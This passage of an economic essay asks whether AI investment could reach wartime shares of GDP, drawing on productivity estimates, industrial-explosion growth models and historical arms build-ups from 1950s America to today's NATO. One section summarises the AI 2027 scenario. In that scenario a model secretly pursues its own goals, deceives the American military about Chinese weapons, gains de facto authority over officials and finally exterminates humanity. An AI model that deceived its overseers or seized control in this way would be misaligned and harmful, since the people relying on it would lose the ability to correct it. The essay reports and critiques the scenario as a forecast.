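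Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much. Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 for three scenarios running to 2030. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reached 20 percent by extrapolating from experiments in which people worked with successively larger models. That calculation leaves out the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate. Including it, at Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent, would lower the result to less than 5 percent.

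Customers won't pay more for AI than it saves them, so each estimate also implies a rough limit on capex. The last column shows this limit, calculated by dividing the gain by the 1.2 derived above and ignoring foreign sales.

| Estimate | Productivity gain | Period | Capex it could support, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 10 years | 0.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.7% | 6 years | 0.6 |
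| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.1% | 6 years | 2.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 10 years | 5.7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4% | 6 years | 11 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | 10 years | 17 |

If Acemoglu is right, companies have already spent too much. But even the highest estimate would justify spending less than half of the wartime share, so the economic argument doesn't depend on his.

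That number now looks low. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national data showed signs of a gain from AI. Acemoglu still put the gain at roughly 0.55 percent in June, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In August he praised AI's mathematical proofs but saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, according to *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By October he had acknowledged that AI agents arrived sooner than expected, but maintained that businesses were slow to use them in production, according to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

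A more basic objection is that the formula counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out faster research. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports a warning from Korinek, who leads economic research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Economists disagree about whether the tasks that still need people would prevent this explosion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones in which these "weak links" hold growth back, and a rival model in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

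### Where earlier technology booms peaked

Investment in general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use, such as electricity and railways) has peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP in past booms, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The bank expects AI investment inside the United States to rise from 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. It thinks the consensus forecast for 2027 is probably too low, but that even large upward revisions would leave AI investment within the historical range.

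eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reports that the bank expects AI to raise US labour productivity by 15 percent over a decade. One can therefore believe in large gains from AI and still expect capital spending to stay far below wartime levels.

The range is a weak constraint, though, because it rests on a handful of cases, and none of those technologies could do research or replace office workers. Forecasters have also underestimated this boom before. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025* was far too low, since five American firms alone spent $381 billion on capex of all kinds that year. AI investment is also climbing faster than investment did in earlier booms. On a chart from the fund manager Vanguard, which uses a narrower measure than Goldman's, AI reaches about 1.1 percentage points before its fourth year, whereas railways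 and telecoms took about five years to peak at 1.2 or 1.3.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why demand might grow slowly even if AI keeps improving. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption by people and organizations. Adoption is the slow part because companies have to reorganize their work and, in risky fields, show that a system is safe. Factories, for instance, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their layouts, which took decades.

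If they are right, revenue will arrive too slowly to justify doubling capex every year, and being first will be worth less. CNAS similarly argues that the first country to build the most advanced models won't necessarily be the one that gains a lasting economic and military advantage from AI.

AI companies can avoid some of this delay by using AI themselves. A lab that uses AI to write code or run experiments doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganize. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that competition can also force companies to adopt AI even when the gains are small, because they would fall behind if they didn't. That explains why companies enter the race better than it explains why they would spend trillions on it, since a small advantage justifies only a small outlay.

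### When extra money raises prices

Even with unlimited funds, companies would still need chips, gas turbines and skilled workers, and the supply of these can't grow quickly. If buyers double their spending on chips in a year and chipmakers can raise output by only 30 percent, the average price rises by 54 percent. AI's share of GDP would nearly double that year, even though buyers would get only 30 percent more chips.

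Markets already show some strain. Waits for gas turbines are long, and Goldman Sachs reports that import prices, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips are near the top of their range since 2022. War doesn't remove such shortages. Todd Harrison notes that American factories made only 10 percent of the artillery and tanks that US forces used in the First World War, despite the government's wartime powers. Production rose faster in the Second World War because the country had idle capacity that it largely lacks today.

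Goldman reads the same high prices as a sign of strong near-term growth. High prices also reward suppliers who expand, so scarcity limits how fast AI spending can usefully rise more than it limits how high spending can eventually go. This matters most for forecasts in which spending reaches wartime levels within four or five years. A government could move scarce equipment to AI sooner by ordering suppliers to fill AI orders first, but that again requires political will.

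### What would refute this view

Spending in 2028 will be an early test. Goldman forecasts 1.4 percent of world GDP, which is roughly $1.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion, while Dylan Patel expects $3–4 trillion. If AI investment inside the United States passed 5 percent of GDP and kept climbing, the historical range would no longer be a useful guide. If revenue kept pace, the low productivity estimates would also be wrong, but demand would still set the limit. Companies would show that demand was not the limit only if they kept raising their spending for years after investors had stopped expecting to get their money back.

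The absorption argument would fail if the output of chips and turbines grew as fast as spending on them. The political argument would fail if, with no major power at war, Congress raised taxes or borrowing by several percent of GDP to pay for AI, or rationed household electricity to supply data centers.

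## The case that AI systems will remove the limits themselves

The case against a peacetime mobilization is that voters would refuse the sacrifices and investors would stop lending. Some researchers expect AI systems to weaken both limits by planning production, running companies, advising governments and eventually doing the physical work. Few of them ask whether this could bring wartime intensity without a war, but their forecasts imply that it could.

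The argument has two independent parts. The first is that AI managers might reinvest nearly everything their companies earn and steer many companies towards one goal. The second is that an automated industry might become enormous by building more of itself, without anyone consuming less.

### Better decisions in the economy as it is

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has written most of the recent economic analysis. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital. An AI manager could pay no dividends and spend the money on expansion instead. Copies of one AI system could run a steelmaker, a power company and a chip factory, and fix a shortage in one before it stopped work in the others. American wartime controls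 took eighteen months to emerge, and AI planners might need much less time.

It would still be hard to reach a wartime share of GDP through AI decisions alone. Even if AI managers ran every business and reinvested every dollar that capital earns, leaving nothing for shareholders, landlords or lenders, investment would just about reach 40 percent of GDP, and much of it would have to replace old equipment. The argument therefore depends mainly on growth, although AI decisions could start that growth.

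### How *AI 2027* gets to robot factories

The most detailed scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The authors called it their best guess, though their median forecasts for powerful AI were somewhat later than its dates.

The race starts with people in charge. In 2026 China begins merging its AI research into one state-led effort, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research that year. When safety researchers warn that the newest model may be working against the company, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. That model designs a successor, Agent-5, which secretly pursues goals of its own. By mid-2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations.

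Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems tell the Chinese government the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into expanding production. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AI systems exterminate humanity.

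In the story's other ending, people keep control of AI, and the build-up still happens. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, sets out to buy a tenth of America's car factories, which *AI 2027* estimates would cost it a fraction of a percent of its shares. Those factories could make 100,000 robots a month, and planners expect a million a month by the middle of 2028. AI development continues even though most voters want it to stop.

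The authors' benchmark is the switch from making cars to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. They assume that superintelligent AI could convert factories about five times as fast, because it could guide every worker by phone while tracking every supplier. At that speed, the shift of 31 or 32 points of GDP that took the United States two years would take about five months. The fivefold speedup is a guess, and the authors give only one example to support it. Nvidia's chief executive claimed that Elon Musk built a giant data center in about a tenth of the usual time, a claim the authors say they take with a "massive grain of salt".

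Fear and money still matter in this scenario. The generals accept the build-up because they believe in an enemy's weapons, so AI has only replaced the event that would otherwise have alarmed them. Investors pay for the zones because they expect to get rich. AI makes both groups much easier to persuade, but it doesn't remove the need for their consent.

### A sector that doubles every year

Growth could matter more than persuasion. Suppose that automated mines, power plants and factories have a net output worth 1 percent of GDP a year, reinvest all of it and double in size every year. After n years their output equals 2ⁿ percent of the original GDP, so it reaches 40 percent when n = log 40 / log 2, or after about 5.3 years. In the last of those years it grows by 20 points of the original GDP, about as much as American defense purchases grew in 1942.

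Nobody outside the sector has to consume less, because the sector's own production supplies what it needs to grow. Economic growth also provided the resources for the American war effort, largely by putting idle workers and factories to use. Here, robots would take their place. The sector's share is a little smaller when measured against the enlarged economy. If everything else stayed the same size, the sector would be 29 percent of total output after 5.3 years and would take about six years to reach 40 percent.

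The starting capital is affordable. An economy that doubles every year by reinvesting all its net output must produce about 69 cents a year for each dollar of capital. A sector growing this way with an output of 1 percent of GDP needs capital worth 1.4 percent of GDP, or about $450 billion in 2026. The five largest data-center companies are spending more than that in a year, but they are buying data centers, and no one can yet buy an industry that reproduces itself.

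### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The one-year doubling time comes from two separate attempts to estimate how fast such an industry could grow. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, offered the earlier one as a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, and AI tells them how to do it better, for example by watching through cameras that they wear.
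- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
- **Nanotechnology.** Machines on a very small scale build things, and the amount of physical labour could double in days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the physical work. They get a factor of two from making average workers as good as the best, a factor of three from running companies as well as the best ones, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs. That is probably too high, since factories also need machines, power and materials, which good instructions don't supply. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates much smaller gains from better management. It reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry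 gets roughly 50 percent more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and that only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time for the robot stage in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and better AI management could shorten that to a year or less. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would bring it back down to about one.

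The estimate is tentative, and the note isn't consistent about it. One passage in the appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". If each took three years, the sector in the example would need 16 years to pass 40 percent. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder used much more detailed data from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and from its tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder asked how fast all these industries could grow together if machines did all the work and every industry reinvested its output. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate.

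The calculation looks for the fastest growth rate g at which production still covers its own needs:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital. K is the capital required per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

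Binder's model uses the production methods of 2017 and assumes no new technology beyond full automation. A robot costs $30,000, and $425,000 of computing equipment replaces more than a hundred office workers. The computing figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. But even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy in the model would still double in about two years at current operating hours.

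The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row includes the conditions of the rows above it. The "1% to 40%" columns show how many years the sector in the example would take to pass 40 percent of the original GDP at each growth rate.

| Condition added | Doubling time at current operating hours, years | 1% to 40%, years | Doubling time working round the clock, years | 1% to 40%, years |
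|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 11.5 |

Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table, so the result depends heavily on who decides how much to reinvest. The last row comes from a standard economic model in which a planner weighs present against future consumption. Binder also calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The sector would then pass 40 percent in about nine years, and the goods it supplied to people would also double every 20 months.

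The model's assumptions about production methods may be too conservative. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and an economy that doubles every year has little need for machines that last decades. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months before consumption slows growth.

AI equipment would make up very little of this fast-growing economy. Construction would account for 19.5 percent of output and machinery for 17.1 percent, but robot manufacturing for only 1.4 percent and data centers for 0.5 percent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change. Still, AI could cause a wartime-scale industrial build-up while spending on data centers stayed far below 40 percent of GDP.

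### The first few years

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already reorganized around machinery, metals and construction. The United States would need several years after AGI arrived to reorganize this way. In Binder's simulation of that period, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

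Growth would cause some hardship in this period. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Some resources would go into robots, factories and chips instead of consumer goods. A war economy begins with a similar shift, except that here prices would ration what is left. More people might work in factories for a while, which would raise some households' incomes, but all households would face higher prices.

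### Who would approve the reinvestment

An AI system that runs a company doesn't own it. Shareholders can demand dividends, directors can replace the management, and governments can tax the profits and spend them on pensions.

Binder replies that anyone who held back would fall behind their competitors. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other produces more than twice as much. A two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production, and therefore many more weapons.

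This is the race argument with a more convincing prize, because officials can count a rival's factories more easily than they can judge its lead in AI research, and the gains would arrive within months. Investors would also see quick returns, since a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

But competition wouldn't push every owner to reinvest nearly all their profits. A government that fears conquest has to keep up, and so does a company that might lose its market. A pension fund, however, could take half the profits each year and still get richer quickly. Nearly total reinvestment would therefore require either a frightened government or AI systems that owners could no longer overrule. If about half the profits were reinvested, the sector would still reach a wartime size, but a few years later.

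### Whether machines can be the customers

A company that makes robots to build factories that make more robots may eventually run out of buyers. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) warns that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would rapidly outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. The essay compares the result to China's ghost cities, where developers built homes that nobody lived in.

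Binder avoids part of the problem by measuring physical output instead of GDP. If machines make goods in vast quantities, the goods become cheap, and a sector's value could grow much more slowly than its production. The "40 percent" in the example is therefore measured at the old prices. At the new prices, the automated sector might never reach 40 percent of GDP, even if it produced more steel and machinery than the whole American war economy did.

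Lack of demand probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Those people would need incomes to buy the goods, though, and many would have lost their wages to automation. A government that wants the output for itself doesn't need consumers to buy it. The American government bought tanks in the Second World War, and a government in an arms race could buy drones in the same way. Lack of demand is therefore a stronger objection to a build-up that relies on private investors than to one that a government pays for.

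It's also a minority position among economists who have modelled full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would "dramatically raise the growth rate", as long as machines can reproduce themselves. They treat automating research as something that would speed up the transformation but might not cause it by itself.

### How far off the robots are

All these calculations start from the point when machines can do nearly every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. In August 2026 Binder wrote that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of competent control rather than hardware, because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder argues that an AI system that could do every remote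 job could also learn to operate a robot.

Getting from a good prototype to an industry could take longer. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working humanoid and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. This forecast still implies rapid growth. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever built by 2025, and going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year.

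Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends recent production trends to get about 75 million humanoids by 2031, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls naive. Production would have to double roughly every seven or eight months for six years. Industrial robot arms are a less encouraging precedent, since factories already made close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s and production has grown steadily but slowly since.

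Some tasks might resist automation for a long time and hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Binder answers that workers freed from the automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans still handled one task in 20, a sector producing 40 percent of today's GDP would need only about 2 percent of today's workforce, assuming it was otherwise as labour-intensive as the average industry. If they handled half the tasks, it would need 20 percent. A few tasks that couldn't be automated wouldn't prevent a build-up on a wartime scale, but if robots could do only half the work, employers would have to compete for scarce workers, as they did in the war.

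### Whether people would hand over the decisions

AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. By August 2026, researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, according to Binder, and AI had begun to produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems. This fits the early part of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development in 2026 and matches the best human programmers in March 2027.

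The later steps are more doubtful. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, agrees that AI will automate research. But it expects a superhuman programmer to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, not 5 times, because researchers have to test their ideas with large experiments, and programmers can't supply the computing power those need. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, replies that smarter researchers would use the same computing power more efficiently. If Inference Magazine is right, the build-up would start later but wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

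AI systems have less of a track record in management. Binder compares Anthropic's AI model Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand, and says he has tried and failed to automate his own job. These systems have improved quickly, so his assessment could soon be out of date. But someone would also have to grant them the legal authority to direct a national economy.

In *AI 2027*, officials gradually give the AI authority without ever voting to do so. They use it for hours every day and find that its advice is better than anyone else's, and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. This is plausible for routine decisions, because a manager whose AI adviser is usually right has little reason to overrule it. It's less plausible for an arms build-up. Inference Magazine objects that great powers value strategic stability and would be alarmed by the prospect of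 a decisive advantage, whereas the scenario's committee is jubilant about it. Leaders who valued stability would want to check the AI's claims about enemy weapons, especially if the same AI asked for the factories.

Governments could also forbid the build-up. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because a state or country that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years and "someone would say yes". That assumes at least one place has enough industry, energy and access to chips to start, and that stronger countries leave it alone. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. In 2023 Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by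 the end of the century at about even.

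## How much states have spent on arms without fighting

States have often armed against each other for years before fighting, or without fighting at all. Their budgets show how much of its economy a government could devote to arms when it feared a rival but was not at war. In wartime, the most a country can spend on defense seems to be 35 to 45 percent of GDP, by Todd Harrison's rough reading of the historical data. In peacetime, a few dictatorships have reached 15 to 25 percent, and the United States spent about 10 percent for several years. Israel reached 30 percent, but it had just fought a war and had a rich ally.

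### The American build-up after 1950

The American case is the best documented. Much like the argument for an AI race, it began with a paper warning that a rival would soon have a dangerous new capability.

After the Second World War, the United States cut defense spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by fiscal 1948. That year the defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked for about $18 billion for fiscal 1950. President Harry Truman had set a budget ceiling, and Forrestal got only $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. As Drew recounts in *NSC-68*, a small group of State and Defense department officials had to devise a new strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the work.

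*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper drafted by Nitze's group, reached Truman in April 1950. It predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It estimated that the Soviet Union spent 13.8 percent of its output on the military, against 6 to 7 percent in the United States, and that in an emergency the United States could devote more than 50 percent to arms and foreign aid.

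NSC 68 also argued that the United States had the capacity for a build-up, needed only to decide on one, and could carry it out without lowering living standards. Industrial production had fallen by roughly a quarter since 1944, and the number of Americans out of work had risen from 670,000 to about 4.75 million by March 1950. If the economy grew towards its potential, the government could draw the resources for the build-up from that growth.

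Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top officials (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, 2004). The paper didn't change the budget. Congress was still working on a military appropriation of $13.5 billion for fiscal 1951 when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Time reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved another $11.6 billion before that bill was finished. Teaching American History's *NSC 68* puts the military request at less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and more than $60 billion in 1951. In December 1950, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, Truman declared a national emergency and sped up the build-up so that forces planned for 1954 would be ready by mid-1952.

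The table gives the results as percentages of GDP, from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*.

| Fiscal year | Defense outlays | Other federal outlays | Receipts | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 14.4 | −1.1 |
| 1951 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 1.9 |
| 1952 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | −0.4 |
| 1953 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 18.7 | −1.7 |
| 1954 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 18.5 | −0.3 |
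| 1956 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 0.9 |
| 1959 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 16.2 | −2.6 |

Defense spending rose by 9.2 percentage points of GDP in three years. Higher receipts covered 4.3 points of the increase, and a fall in other federal spending as a share of GDP covered 4.4, so the government hardly needed to borrow more. In the peak spending years of the Second World War, it had borrowed more than half of what it spent.

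### How much of it was for Korea

*Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), a Congressional Research Service report, estimates that the Korean War cost 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952, when all defense spending came to 13.2 percent. On that estimate, the war accounts for about half of the increase in defense's share of GDP since 1950, and the wider build-up against the Soviet Union accounts for the other half.

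The split between the cost of the Korean War and the permanent build-up depends on the method. CRS drew a straight line from average spending in the three years before the war to the average in the three years after, and counted everything above the line as the cost of the war. But the permanent build-up didn't follow a straight line. Truman was rushing to equip forces for Europe as well as Korea, so this method counts some of the early spending on the build-up as a cost of the war.

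Truman himself attributed less of the spending to Korea. In an April 1951 message to Congress (Truman Library, 1951), he said the budget's main emphasis was on preparing for all-out war. He expected security programmes, including aid to allies and stockpiles of materials, to take about 20 percent of national output by mid-1952. That was less than half of the Second World War peak, but he told Congress it would still require higher taxes and controls on scarce materials. Defense outlays peaked lower, at 14.2 percent in fiscal 1953, although the two measures don't cover quite the same things.

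The years after the Korean War are better evidence of what rivalry alone can support than any attempt to divide up the war years. The armistice came on 27 July 1953, less than four weeks into fiscal 1954, and defense still took 13.1 percent of GDP that year. Much of this paid for weapons the government had ordered during the fighting. The share then fell to 10.8 percent and stayed close to 10 percent from fiscal 1956 to 1959, barely moving after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. So the rivalry alone supported a military budget about twice as large, relative to the economy, as the one Truman had defended in early 1950, although it took a war to raise the budget to that level.

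Defense's share fell gradually to 7.4 percent in fiscal 1965 as the economy grew, then rose to 9.4 percent in 1968 during the Vietnam War. By 1979 it was down to 4.6 percent. Ronald Reagan's build-up in the 1980s, the largest in American history without a major war, raised it to 6.2 percent, but by 1999 it had fallen to 3.0 percent.

### Why Eisenhower held spending down

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe, so it was hard to accuse him of neglecting defense. He wanted to spend less because he expected the contest to last for decades. In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (1953), he rejected preparing for one year of greatest danger. He argued that complete military security would require the government to direct workers, allocate materials and fix prices and wages, turning the country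 into a "garrison state". He also thought Soviet leaders hoped to ruin the United States by making it spend too much.

In private, Eisenhower was more specific about how long Americans would consent to sacrifices. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 7 October record his view that they would make them voluntarily for one, two or three years, but that "no eloquence would sell this proposition" for the indefinite future. After that, the government would have to compel them. The previous administration had left behind a plan for around $20 billion of additional spending, about 5 percent of a year's GDP, and Eisenhower wanted people to know at what point such spending would do more harm than good.

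His cabinet was divided. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, argued that the American standard of living had never been higher and that the country could spend more without changing its way of life, provided people understood that the spending was vital. Eisenhower was answering Wilson when he made his remark about eloquence. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, agreed with the president and added that the country could stand heavy taxation for five years but not for twenty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were prepared to change the way of life if necessary.

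The policy that the National Security Council (1953) adopted later that month committed the government to roughly balancing the budget unless the world situation changed. Tax rates were already close to their wartime peak, and the deficit for fiscal 1953 had reached $9.4 billion by the Council's figures. The Council admitted that nobody could say in advance what level of spending would seriously damage the economy. Its policy relied heavily on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large armies. Eisenhower told radio listeners that three aircraft with modern weapons could do nearly as much damage as the 2,700 planes used in the breakout from Normandy. A rivalry can become more dangerous while its cost falls, and the same might happen with AI if developers find much cheaper ways to build powerful models.

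Wilson was right that the United States could bear 10 percent. It spent that much through the later 1950s without wage and price controls, and households kept getting richer. But it never tested whether it could sustain 15 or 20 percent, the levels Eisenhower had warned about.

### The Soviet burden

The Soviet Union kept up a heavier military burden for about forty years, but nobody knows exactly how heavy. The American government estimated it at one-sixth of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, for 1953. In the early 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put it at 6 to 8 percent, but in 1976 it raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent.

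The CIA had learned that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many rubles as it had assumed, not that there were twice as many of them. This meant Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought. Suppose a country's civilian output is worth 900 and its weapons are worth 100, so the military share is 10 percent. If the true price of the weapons is double, they are worth 200 out of 1,100, and the share rises to 18 percent even though the army is the same.

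Errors in estimating Soviet military spending were hard to avoid because planners set prices that didn't reflect scarcity. An arms factory could get first pick of steel and engineers at an official price that didn't reflect the loss to civilian industry. The published defense budget was little help. It was about 20 billion rubles in 1988, but a year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion.

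The CIA estimated Soviet military spending by counting the forces, working out what each part would cost and adding up the results. For comparisons with American spending, it priced everything in dollars. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected that valuing millions of poorly paid conscripts at American wages made the Soviet effort look too large. Other critics thought the CIA's ruble estimates were far too low and put the true burden at 20 percent of GNP or more. The CIA's own figure for the mid-1980s was 15 to 17 percent. In 1990 Gorbachev put the burden at 18 percent of national income, but the Soviet definition left out most services, so the equivalent share of GNP would be lower.

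Most mainstream estimates fall between 12 and 17 percent. Even the critics' higher figures are only about half the share the Soviet Union spent in 1942 and 1943.

### Germany before 1939

Germany shows how fast a dictatorship can rearm before a war. Historians estimate that its military spending rose from no more than about 3 percent of national income in 1933 to between 17 and 20 percent in 1938. It grew by roughly 3 percentage points a year, about the same pace as the American build-up after 1950.

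The Nazi regime started with millions of unemployed people it could put to work. It had abolished the trade unions and held wages down, which kept consumption from growing as fast as output. To hide some of the borrowing, it paid arms companies with bills from a shell company called Mefo. The central bank promised to exchange these bills for cash, and Mefo had issued about 12 billion marks' worth by 1938.

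Foreign currency was harder to create. Germany imported much of its iron ore, copper, rubber and oil, and factories that made weapons weren't making exports to pay for these imports. The country nearly ran out of reserves in 1934, and the government began requiring licences for imports. In 1936, after another shortage, Hitler launched a Four Year Plan to make synthetic fuel and rubber at home, at much higher cost. The government rationed steel from 1937, even to the armed forces. In January 1939 the central bank's directors warned Hitler that military spending threatened the currency, and he dismissed the bank's president, Hjalmar Schacht.

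Historians dispute whether these strains made Hitler go to war sooner, but he was certainly arming to fight, so the twenty percent Germany spent in 1938 is weak evidence of what it could have kept up in a lasting peace. The United States wouldn't face the same currency problem in an AI build-up, since it can pay for imported servers in dollars, though it would face something like the steel problem if several projects needed the same turbines.

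### Israel and North Korea

Israel spent 30 percent of its GDP on its military in 1975, the highest share for any country not at war at the time. Egypt and Syria had attacked it in October 1973, and clashes with Syria continued until May 1974. Israel was replacing its losses and expected to fight again. It bought many of its weapons abroad, and the United States paid for a large part of them, beginning with $2.2 billion in emergency aid in late 1973, so Israelis didn't have to give up 30 percent of what they produced. In 2025, when Israel was at war for much of the year, it spent only 7.8 percent of a far larger GDP on its military.

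North Korea may be the only state that has spent at wartime levels for decades without a war. American government estimates of its military spending in the 2010s range from a fifth to a quarter of GDP, but these are guesses, because the country publishes no reliable accounts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) leaves North Korea out of its totals.

### Rearmament today

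Today's rearmament is modest by these standards. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on security by 2035, with 3.5 percent of GDP for defense itself and up to 1.5 percent for related areas such as roads, ports and cyber security. They did so in the fourth year of a major war on NATO's border, after years of American pressure. By SIPRI's count, 23 of the 32 members spent at least 2 percent of GDP on their militaries in 2025.

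Germany spent 2.3 percent of GDP on its military that year and plans to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. To pay for the increase, the government exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing. The plan would raise military spending by 0.3 percentage points of GDP a year, about a third as fast as the hyperscalers' capital spending is growing as a share of American GDP.

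Russia spent an estimated 7.5 percent of GDP on its military in 2025, while fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. That is around half the share that the Soviet Union spent in peacetime. Russia's military spending also made up 20 percent of all its government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Algeria was not in open war but spent more of its GDP than Russia, 8.8 percent, largely because of its long dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara.

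The countries closest to a conflict between the United States and China spend a much smaller share of GDP. SIPRI puts the United States at 3.1 percent and China at an estimated 1.7 percent, the same as China's average since 2016. Taiwan spent 2.1 percent, despite regular Chinese military drills around the island. Its government set a goal of 5 percent by 2030 after Donald Trump called for 10 percent. CSIS analysts want the United States to reach 5 percent too, but think a substantial rise would be very difficult without an existential threat or a direct attack.

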